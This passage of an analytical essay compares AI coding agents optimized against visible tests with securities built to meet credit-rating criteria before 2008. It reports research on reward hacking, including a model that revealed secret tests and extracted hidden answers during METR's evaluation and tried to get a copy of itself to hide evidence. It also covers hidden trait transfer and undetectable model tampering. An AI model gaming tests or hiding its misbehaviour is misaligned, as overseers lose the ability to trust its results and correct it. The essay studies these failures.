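The reading results have since come into doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information. The reward model received none of the passage. When they repeated the training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

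The original model's accuracy had been close to 50% throughout, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. It usually had no way to learn the right answer, so it could increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the missing text and also on the older model or the lack of reasoning. They did not repeat the human study, so people might still approve more of the corrected model's remaining errors.

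*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an earlier version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

That defence is reasonable for the reward model but weaker for the model being trained, since a developer would normally let that model read the text it is asked about. The reading experiment is best understood as an extreme case in which the reward could barely reflect correctness. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Once the reward could depend on the passage, correctness and reward improved together.

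The critique affects the programming result less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training and most problem descriptions were complete. Still, about 30% of the descriptions were cut off, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

### Security holes in code that works

Evidence from larger models comes from studies of code security, which researchers can measure with tests that the agent never saw. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features that human programmers had once written with a security hole and later repaired. They removed each feature from its program and asked agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. The best-performing combination, SWE-Agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but 79.3% of that code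 was vulnerable, so only 11.8% of all tasks ended with code that both worked and was secure.

Every task was one that a human had got wrong, so the human failure rate was 100% by construction, and the agents' failure rate on ordinary tasks is probably well below 79.3%. The figures therefore do not show that agents are less careful than people. The result is consistent with inheritance, since the agents often repeated people's mistakes. Security and functional correctness may also compete to some extent. When the researchers told agents which kind of weakness to avoid, security improved but functional correctness fell by about 7 points.

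In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also recreated situations in which people had introduced vulnerabilities. The best agent produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time. They counted code as vulnerable only if an attack known to work on the original flaw still worked. They called code suspicious if it only triggered a new warning from an automatic scanner, because scanners raise false alarms.

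Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, confirmed 170 vulnerable patches among 1,030 runs of seven agent systems. All 170 had passed the available functional checks. In 48% of them the agent had left out a necessary protection, in 31% it had introduced a new weakness, and in 21% its protection was inadequate. In one example, a program built a system command from user-supplied text, which lets an attacker insert commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but the program still ran the command. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless text.

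All seven systems used GPT-4o mini, so the 17% rate is weak evidence about current agents. Different systems often produced similar insecure solutions, possibly because they shared a model. If the maintainer gets her four patches from four different products that share a model, the patches' flaws may not be independent.

### When hidden attributes improve too

*PatchBench* (2026) tests how well agents repair known vulnerabilities. The easiest check is whether the original exploit, the attack that demonstrated the vulnerability, still works. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 97.2% of the original exploits, but only 59.2% of its repairs also passed further checks on security and whether the program still behaved properly.

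The table compares older and newer models within the same agent software. The first three rows of Claude Code results come from Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark*, which runs newer agents on an extended version of Zhao and colleagues' tasks. The visible check is the original exploit in *PatchBench* and the functional tests in the Endor Labs benchmark. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

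| Benchmark and agent | Model | Passes visible check | Passes hidden checks too | Share of passing code with a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs, Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
| Endor Labs, Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Endor Labs, Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| *PatchBench*, OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 56% |
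| *PatchBench*, OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 48% |
| *PatchBench*, OpenHands | GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% |
| *PatchBench*, OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 41% |

GPT-5.6 Sol stopped only slightly more of the original exploits than GPT-5, but far more of its repairs passed the other checks. A maintainer who could see only whether the exploit still worked would have noticed almost no difference between the two models. The improvement on the other checks looks like favourable drift from training for general skill, though OpenAI may have rewarded similar security checks during training, in which case they were part of the objective even though the maintainer could not see them.

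In the Endor Labs results, Opus 4.6 completed many more tasks than Sonnet 4, but a maintainer who accepted only working code would have received about the same share of vulnerable patches from either. Training seems to have improved what the functional tests measured while barely changing how often working code was vulnerable, as inheritance would predict.

Endor Labs sells security software, so it has an interest in showing that agents write insecure code. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code ranked only fourteenth on the company's list. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* reports that by September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on both working and secure code. When the company inspected that run, it also found signs that the agent had recalled a known solution, so agents may sometimes pass a security test by remembering a published fix.

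### Patches that maintainers would refuse

Project maintainers also care about documentation, tests and readable code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, and none was ready to merge.

Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. These faults were about as common in the 11 patches that failed, so in this small sample, passing was almost uninformative about the qualities the tests didn't measure. METR estimated that the passing patches would each take 26 minutes to repair, while the original human work had taken an average of 1.3 hours, so the patches were still useful, but less so than the pass rate suggested.

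In METR's larger study, maintainers would have refused about half of the passing patches, and the faults they found changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly fix the problem. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. Such an attribute can therefore improve with little change in the test score.

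METR also compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to be rising more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But this difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether the gap is growing, though it gives good evidence that the gap exists.

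### AI code compared with human code

If models simply inherited human flaws, their code should have about the same flaws as human code at about the same rates. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) tested this in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* on 787,562 pairs of functions (small units of a program) in Python, Java and C. They took each human function from an open-source project and had models write another version from its description. The models were from OpenAI's GPT family, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

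The AI functions had roughly half as many lines and branches as the human functions. In Python and Java, automatic scanners reported more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI code than in the human code. In C, however, the AI code had fewer serious memory-safety problems, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data. Among other defects, the human code had more of the problems typical of old, much-revised projects, while the AI code repeated simple faults such as unused parameters.

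Exact inheritance cannot explain differences that point in opposite directions in different languages. Drift could explain them, but so could imperfect imitation or the way the researchers set the task. The models saw only a short description, whereas the human authors knew the whole project and may have revised their functions for years. Where the models' code had fewer branches, the models may have left out the handling of unusual cases, or the human versions may have accumulated extra features. A scanner's warning is weaker evidence of a security flaw than a working attack.

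Improta and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, 600 tasks chosen because they tended to produce problems. Scanners found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. Because the tasks were chosen this way, the maintainer shouldn't expect the same rates from her own agent.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of counting only passes

An agent can also pass a test by a method that the evaluators would reject. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

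METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and the last is far beyond the range where its tasks give reliable results. Still, someone who saw only which tasks the model passed would get a figure more than twenty times that of someone who also checked how it passed them.

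One would expect competition to produce this pattern, because when training rewards passing, an agent that refuses to cheat on a hard task gives up reward. But METR measured only the finished model and did not compare it with versions trained on other rewards, so its results don't show what caused the cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and the instructions to the agent can affect how often a model cheats.

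A lower rate in a later model would not necessarily mean that the model cheats less. METR can count only the cheating it detects, and it warns that training could teach models to avoid detection. The reports that OpenAI shared with METR included cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Interpreting a fall in detected cheating would require a separate measure of how much cheating the detectors miss. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

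### Traits carried by unrelated data

A model can inherit an attribute from another model even when nobody can find that attribute in the training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction did not have this effect.

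A harmful trait passed on in the same way. The researchers started with a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They had it write lists of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to some ordinary questions, although readers would see nothing malicious in the lists.

The trait generally did not pass between different base models (the models before this extra training). For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had little effect on a model from another family. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, apparently because they had started from the same initial parameters. The trait also did not pass when the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. If the numbers had contained a hidden message about owls, other models could probably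 have picked it up too.

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the effect depends on the base model. Suppose two models start with the same parameters and one, the teacher, then changes slightly. If the other, the student, takes a small enough training step toward imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs, its parameters cannot move away from the teacher's and will generally move closer. The student may therefore also pick up traits unrelated to those inputs. The proof covers only small steps, but the experiments suggest that the effect can persist in ordinary training.

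This limits what the maintainer could achieve by cleaning up training data. Suppose her project trained its next agent on the current agent's patches, after she had removed every patch with a fault she could see. If both agents came from the same base model, the new one might still pick up habits that appear nowhere in the remaining patches. Using a different base model would make this much less likely, but the new agent could still learn any bugs she had missed in the code.

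## Securities built to meet credit-rating criteria before 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks designed complex securities to earn high credit ratings, and investors bought them largely because of those ratings. The investors were the selectors, and the generator was the issuers who assembled the securities together with the lenders who supplied the loans. The rating was the main visible attribute, and investors who looked no further could not see how a security would fare in a bad slump. This hidden weakness eventually showed up in thousands of securities at about the same time, so economists have been able to study how it arose.

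A credit rating grades how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB to lower grades, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. Investors call anything below BBB− speculative, or junk.

### Pooling and tranching

A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells ranked claims on the money they bring in. The lowest-ranked claim, or junior tranche, takes the first losses. The senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything.

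*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) uses two bonds to explain how pooling can create a claim safer than the assets behind it. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10% chance of default. An issuer pools them and sells two $1 claims. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, and the senior claim defaults only if both bonds default. If the bonds default independently, the senior claim defaults 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so half of the pool's face value is a tenth as likely to default as either bond.

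This depends on how often the bonds default together. If p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between defaults, then:

P(both default) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Default correlation | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two risks add up to 20% in every row, because dividing the pool changes who bears the losses but not their average size. With perfect correlation, the senior claim is no safer than a single bond, just as the maintainer could gain nothing by choosing among four patches that always shared a bug.

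Issuers could also pool the riskier claims from several CDOs and divide the pool again, which produced a CDO-squared. In the two-bond example, the junior claim fails 19% of the time. A senior claim on two such junior claims fails only if both of them fail, which happens 3.6% of the time (0.19²) if all defaults are independent.

### Defaults that arrive together

Two securities can have the same chance of default but carry very different risks. Suppose one pension fund holds 100 company bonds and another holds 100 senior tranches, and each security has a 1% chance of defaulting in any year. If the bonds default for reasons particular to each company, the first fund loses an average of one bond a year and hardly ever more than four. If the tranches default only in a severe slump, and then all together, the second fund loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and everything in the remaining year.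 A rating based on the chance of default would be the same for all 200 securities.

Coval and colleagues argue that large pools make senior tranches more like the second fund. One company's bad luck makes little difference in a pool of hundreds, so losses reach the senior tranche only when something hurts many borrowers at once. Investors should therefore demand a higher return on a senior tranche than on a company bond with the same rating. In separate work, they found that the extra return senior tranches paid was far too small. *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012) also concludes that ratings are not enough to price these securities.

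### A simulation of 40 pools

To see how much small errors matter, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, which would earn it a rating of BB+, just below investment grade. A bond that defaulted still paid half its value. The default correlation was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools.

Each pool had three tranches. The junior tranche took losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche took any further losses. A CDO-squared then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided them in the same way. The table gives the rating each tranche would deserve if all the assumptions were right, and the rating it would deserve if one of them were wrong.

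| Tranche | As assumed | Default risk 7.5% | Default risk 10% | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle | BBB− | B+ | CCC | BB− | B+ |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A+ | A+ | BBB− |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | BBB− | Below the scale | B+ | C |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

With the original assumptions, the senior tranche, which makes up 88% of each pool of junk bonds, earns an AAA rating. Doubling the default risk reduces its expected payoff by only about 0.01%, but its rating still falls because the top grades are so close together. Fitch's annual default rates range only from 0.02% for AAA to 0.75% for BBB−. The middle tranche of the CDO-squared also starts with an AAA rating, but doubling the default risk halves its expected payoff.

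An investor who saw only the ratings could not tell these two AAA tranches apart. The simulation may also understate the risk of the CDO-squared, because it treats defaults in different pools as independent. Real mortgages made in the same years would tend to default together, even in different pools.

### From AAA to junk

According to Fitch figures that Coval and colleagues cite, roughly 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate issues. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, and 14% of those initially rated AAA. These CDOs held mostly mortgage-backed securities, so many were in effect CDO-squareds. Of the 30 AAA tranches of this type that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to junk.

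The downgrades were also unusually steep. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that the average downgrade of a structured product in the first three quarters of 2008 was 5.6 steps on the rating scale. The average corporate bond downgrade in 2002, a bad year in which 30% of those bonds were downgraded, was 1.8 steps. A fall of five or six steps so soon after issue suggests that the first rating was wrong, even if the security did not default.

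### Designing to the rating model

Issuers could calculate what would earn a high rating. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that S&P gave arrangers its rating software, CDO Evaluator, for free. One of its outputs, "excess collateral", was the percentage of the assets to remove or add so that the pool would provide just enough support for a chosen rating. Issuers could save money by removing any excess.

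The software estimated how many of a pool's assets might default. For a typical pool in the sample, it estimated at most a 0.14% chance that more than 41% of the assets would default. Since 0.14% was the historical default rate of AAA corporate bonds over seven years, an AAA tranche had to survive defaults of 41%. The software based its estimate on each asset's type, existing rating and maturity, along with simple assumptions about correlation. Two loans that matched on these inputs had the same effect on the estimate. If one paid more interest because lenders thought it riskier, an issuer had a reason to choose that one.

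Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 3,912 tranches of CDOs backed by company loans. The loans had an average rating of B+, well below investment grade, but 71% of the value of the securities made from them was rated AAA. The deals were also similar, with 63% using one of four combinations of ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that issuers followed a standard recipe for getting the highest rating at the lowest cost, though familiar structures also saved investors time.

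However, securities built to satisfy a rating model did not always turn out badly. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, tracked ratings until July 2009. By then, agencies had downgraded 79% of the AAA tranches in CDOs of asset-backed securities, but only 30% of those in CDOs backed by company loans. Issuers had the same software for both. The difference presumably arose because the model left out more about mortgages than about company loans.

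### Ratings that departed from the model

Griffin and Tang obtained one major agency's data on 916 CDOs and compared its model's output with the ratings it gave. Under the model, 63.4% of the average CDO would have qualified for AAA, but the agency rated 75.5% as AAA.

The agency added most where its model was least favourable. It added 27 percentage points to the 43% allowed under the model for the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model output, and almost nothing to the 85% allowed for the top fifth. The reasons issuers could give for an increase, such as insurance or an experienced manager, explained very little of it. CDOs with larger increases were later downgraded more severely, which would be surprising if the agency had been using better information to correct its model.

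The agency also relaxed its standard for the top grade. Among CDOs issued before April 2007, about 1% of AAA tranches met its published AAA limit on default risk, and most of the others met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and standards, it would have rated the AAA tranches BBB on average.

They caution that some factor missing from their data could explain the increases. If it doesn't, investors faced two problems: issuers designed securities to pass a test that left things out, and the agency then passed many securities that had failed it. A better model would have addressed only the first problem.

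### Lenders and the variables that investors saw

The loans themselves also changed. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued from 1997 to 2006. They distinguish hard information, which a lender can document and pass on (a credit score, for example), from soft information, which it can't. An example of soft information is a loan officer's impression that the borrower may soon lose her job, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

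Gathering soft information, for example by interviewing borrowers, costs money. A lender that keeps its loans may find this worthwhile because it bears the losses. If it sells them, the price depends only on what the buyer can verify, so the lender does not recover that cost. As more lenders sell their loans, fewer are likely to gather this information.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Ninety have a 5% chance of default, and the other ten, whose employer is about to close, have a 50% chance. A lender that interviews all the applicants and rejects those ten has an expected default rate of 5%. A lender that accepts everyone without interviews has an expected rate of 9.5%. Investors see the same credit scores in both cases.

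Rajan and colleagues found two signs of such a change, the first in interest rates. A borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house) explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Lenders had apparently stopped using most other information when they set a rate. In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) report that interest rates also became worse at predicting default as lenders sold more of their loans. This suggests that the change did not happen simply because the two variables had become better guides to risk.

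The second sign was that a statistical model fitted to earlier loans predicted too few defaults on later ones. Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to loans from 1997–2000, when lenders sold relatively few, and its error grew as lenders sold more. The error was larger for borrowers with low scores, high loan-to-value ratios or little documentation, for whom an interview would have been most useful. As a check, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to the earliest low-documentation loans and used it to predict defaults on those from 1999 and 2000. The average error was about zero, so the method doesn't seem to produce the bias.

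In the notation used for patches, v is the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, and the flaw is default. P(flaw | v) rose because lenders changed how they chose borrowers. An investor who had measured this probability perfectly in 2000 would still have underestimated the risk of 2006 loans with the same v.

### Rival explanations

House prices fell nationally from about 2006, which would have caused heavy losses however carefully lenders had chosen their borrowers. To allow for this, Rajan and colleagues refitted their model on a moving window of loans and added the change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan. About half of the prediction error remained. The share not due to falling prices could be smaller, because prices in some towns fell much further than the state average. But the original model had also predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001–2004,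 when prices were still rising, so falling prices can't be the whole explanation.

The agencies' treatment of house prices also contributed to the failure. According to an investment firm's account of a March 2007 conference call, reproduced by Coval and colleagues, Fitch said its model assumed that prices would keep rising by a few percent a year. When asked about a long decline of 1% to 2%, Fitch answered, "The models would break down completely." The pools left little protection against such a decline. In a sample of CDOs of asset-backed securities, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that 70% of the average pool was in securities tied to home loans, and about 75% dated from 2005 and 2006.

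Another explanation is that issuers paid for the ratings. Structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, and an analyst at one agency wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored existing deals. The deals with the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

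Competition for fees may have made this worse, but the evidence conflicts. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers shopped for the most lenient agency. Only about 6% of tranches had a single rating, though. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found instead that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that agencies raised ratings above what their models produced when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

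Issuers pay for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds too, yet agencies downgraded very few AAA corporate bonds between 1984 and 2008. So the fees alone can't explain the failure of CDO ratings. The fees probably did more damage with CDOs because a small change in a hard-to-check assumption could raise a tranche's rating from junk to AAA.

Finally, many investors may not have cared. AAA tranches paid more than AAA corporate bonds, and under international banking rules, a bank needed only half as much capital to hold AAA securities as to hold other investment-grade ones. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite a survey of 200 pension sponsors and investment managers in which 75% had minimum ratings for the bonds they bought. An investor who needed the rating and a good return had little reason to look further. The call with Fitch shows that anyone who asked could see the risk from house prices, so for these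 investors it was closer to an attribute they didn't value than one they couldn't see.

Other investors did seem to care about the risk once they understood it. Issuance in the United States fell from about $100 billion a quarter in early 2007 to less than $5 billion a quarter in early 2008. The drop is only a rough disclosure test, because investors were also losing money and facing a credit shortage.

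These explanations are compatible. Falling house prices probably determined the timing of the losses and much of their size, while the fees and the demand for AAA securities help to explain why so few people objected beforehand. None of them explains why borrowers with the same credit scores had become riskier before prices fell. That risk was hidden from investors, who could not have asked for interview notes because nobody had interviewed the borrowers.

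### How far the comparison with AI goes

The lenders behaved much as the theory of proxies predicts an AI system would. Interviews took time and money that a lender could spend on making more loans, and they didn't affect the price of a loan. An agent rewarded for passing tests has the same reason to put less effort into data protection. An arranger who ran the rating software before submitting a deal was in much the same position as an agent that runs the visible tests before submitting a patch.

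The example of the two pension funds suggests a further risk for software, which is that many projects could fail at once. Suppose 1% of an agent's patches lose data. If the failures are unrelated, 100 projects that each accept one patch can expect about one failure in total. If the agent writes the same bug into many projects and one change to a common operating system triggers it, they may all lose data on the same day. A maintainer who knows the agent's flaw rate still doesn't know which outcome to expect. Benmelech and Dlugosz make a similar point about CDOs, which were so uniform in design that any mistake in the rating model affected many deals.

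The comparison is weaker on motive and knowledge, since a coding agent may have no motive to pass off flawed work and may not know that the work is flawed. Issuers earned fees when they sold a deal, and a buyer could typically return a mortgage to its lender only if the borrower defaulted within three months. Some people involved knew that the ratings were unreliable. Under standard assumptions in computer science, a dishonest issuer could even tamper with a CDO in a way no buyer could feasibly detect. But ignorance clearly played a part too, since the banks kept many of these securities themselves. Citigroup alone wrote down $34 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities.

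In the model by Rajan and colleagues, a lender goes back to gathering soft information if it expects to keep enough of its loans, because it bears the losses. An AI system loses nothing when a patch fails two years later, so its developers would instead have to trace such failures back to the patches that caused them and use the failures in training. They can do this only for flaws that somebody eventually notices.

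## How the limit grows with the complexity of proposals

Investors before 2008 had to judge securities that depended on thousands of loans. The maintainer will face a similar problem if her agent moves from small fixes to large changes, because the number of possible interactions between a patch's parts grows faster than the patch.

### Counting interactions

A part here is anything a reviewer can read by itself, such as a function. A patch with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each part can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Some flaws appear only when three or more parts interact. Counting groups of every size gives 2ⁿ subsets, since each part is either in a subset or out of it.

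| Parts | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a minute per pair, the smaller patch takes 45 minutes to check and the larger one takes over 80 hours. A computer that checked a billion subsets a second would need about 40 trillion years for the larger patch.

Most of these subsets never interact, and a good reviewer skips them, so the counts are upper limits. But even if flawed interactions are rare, a large patch is likely to contain one. Suppose each pair of parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, independently of the others. A 10-part patch then has a 4.4% chance of at least one flaw, and a 100-part patch has a 99.3% chance. If only single parts could be flawed, at the same rate, the chances would be 1% and 9.5%.

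The program around the patch matters too. A patch that changes 5 parts of a 1,000-part program has only 10 pairs among its own parts, but 4,975 pairs that join a changed part to an unchanged one. The maintainer doesn't see the unchanged parts when she reads the patch. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one study showing that reviewers need to know the context of a change, and another that linked defects after release to the share of a module's reviewers who lacked expertise in it.

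### Having a property and being free of flaws

Some properties of a patch stay easy to check as it grows. A computer can count its lines or run the project's tests on it at almost any size. Ruling out every flaw may still take much longer, because that means considering every input, every timing and every other program that the patch might affect.

Computer scientists describe a related difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does some input of at most 1,000 characters make this program lose data?" is in NP if each run is short. The proof is an input that causes the loss, which anyone can check by running the program on it.

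A question is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. "Is the program free of harmful inputs?" is in co-NP because one harmful input proves a "no". A "yes" is a claim about every possible input, so showing that one input is harmless doesn't prove it. Most computer scientists believe that NP and co-NP are different. If so, no method of proof can give every safe program a short proof of its safety.

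This belief is about the worst cases. A program with no loops or other repetition clearly stops, and a patch that only corrects the spelling of a comment doesn't lose data. Many useful patches may also have short proofs of safety that someone could find, so we can't tell from the theory how often the maintainer will meet a patch without one.

### Wentworth and Christiano on verification

Wentworth and Christiano have debated whether checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. Wentworth gave a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that halts (eventually stops running), since even a blank program does, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

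Christiano replied that a buyer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If he asked for one that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he got would halt, he would send it back. Similarly, someone who ordered a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and got one that exceeded six inches by a ten-millionth of an inch, could ask for a taller pile instead of a better ruler.

Sending back unclear proposals is a good answer to the halting example, which shows only that nobody can check every possible program. Clarity is a visible attribute of a patch, so a maintainer who sends back every unclear patch has a flaw rate of P(flaw | looks clear), which may well be lower than her present rate. This takes extra attempts, and it works only if the agent can produce a clear version.

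Wentworth's main concern was adversarial pressure. A checker has to be right about every proposal it might get, because an adversary needs to find only one that fools it. That proposal might also seem clear to the buyer when it isn't, so he wouldn't send it back. The pressure can also arise without anyone intending to deceive. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on an imperfect reward was enough to make wrong programs harder to recognise.

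Christiano agreed that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, because a defender has to check everywhere an attacker could have hidden one. But once somebody correctly points out a hole, others can usually confirm it, and AI systems could point out holes. He asked for an example of a hole that people would struggle to confirm even after it was explained.

Wentworth answered that people would mostly miss such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure code. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't confirm an error that one lawyer finds in another's case. Another participant objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons.

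Wentworth is right about flaws that people learn of only through an argument. But flaws that people discover through the damage they cause are a fairer sample, because the damage happens whether or not anyone could have confirmed the flaw beforehand. When a program loses files and an engineer traces the loss to two statements in the wrong order, colleagues can usually check the explanation, although a bug that depends on timing may be hard to reproduce. This supports Christiano for flaws with traceable effects, but it isn't evidence about harm that nobody traces.

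Being able to confirm reported flaws easily also doesn't prove that a patch has no others. An AI reviewer might report several bugs, and the maintainer might confirm and fix each one. When the reports stop, she knows only that this reviewer has found nothing more.

### Traps that buyers cannot find

One can sometimes argue precisely that checking is too hard. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a bank that holds many classes of loans, such as loans to people in one state with similar credit scores. The bank sells many CDOs, each backed by loans from different classes. It knows that some classes are "lemons", in which every loan will default. Buyers know roughly how many lemon classes to expect but not which ones.

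Suppose that each pool has 100 loans, that an ordinary loan defaults half the time, and that a CDO pays unless more than 65 of its loans default. The CDO fails about 0.1% of the time with no lemons and about 11% with 20. If the bank assigns loans to pools at random, the lemons spread out and do little damage. A dishonest bank can instead put extra lemons in a few pools, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap.

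Buyers can see which classes each CDO draws on. They can draw this as a graph with a dot for every class and every CDO, and a line between a class and a CDO if the CDO contains a loan from that class. A booby trap is a group of classes and a group of CDOs with more lines between them than chance would produce, which computer scientists call a dense subgraph. A buyer with unlimited computing power could look for one by trying every group, but there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 classes from 1,000.

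A buyer could detect a clumsy trap with a shortcut. For example, if the same 20 classes kept appearing together, the buyer could notice by comparing classes two at a time. Arora and colleagues assume that a careful seller can make the excess too faint for any fast method to distinguish a trapped set of CDOs from a random one. This is a stronger assumption than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly, because it requires typical instances to be hard rather than only some.

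Confirming a trap is much easier than finding one. If an insider names the classes and the CDOs, a buyer can count the lines between them. But an honest bank knows no simple way to prove that its CDOs contain no trap. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove that the bank tampered with the CDOs even after losing money.

The result doesn't show that any bank did this. In the comments on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the work, a reader objected that real CDOs might be small enough to check, or that buyers might be able to estimate their value closely enough. Boaz Barak acknowledged that he and his co-authors had not studied real securities thoroughly, but he expected the complications of real markets to make the problem harder. The argument also depends on a seller who knows where the lemons are and deliberately hides them, so it has little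 bearing on accidental flaws.

Researchers have proved similar results about machine learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can alter a trained model in a way that no feasible test can detect.

### Reviewers and larger changes

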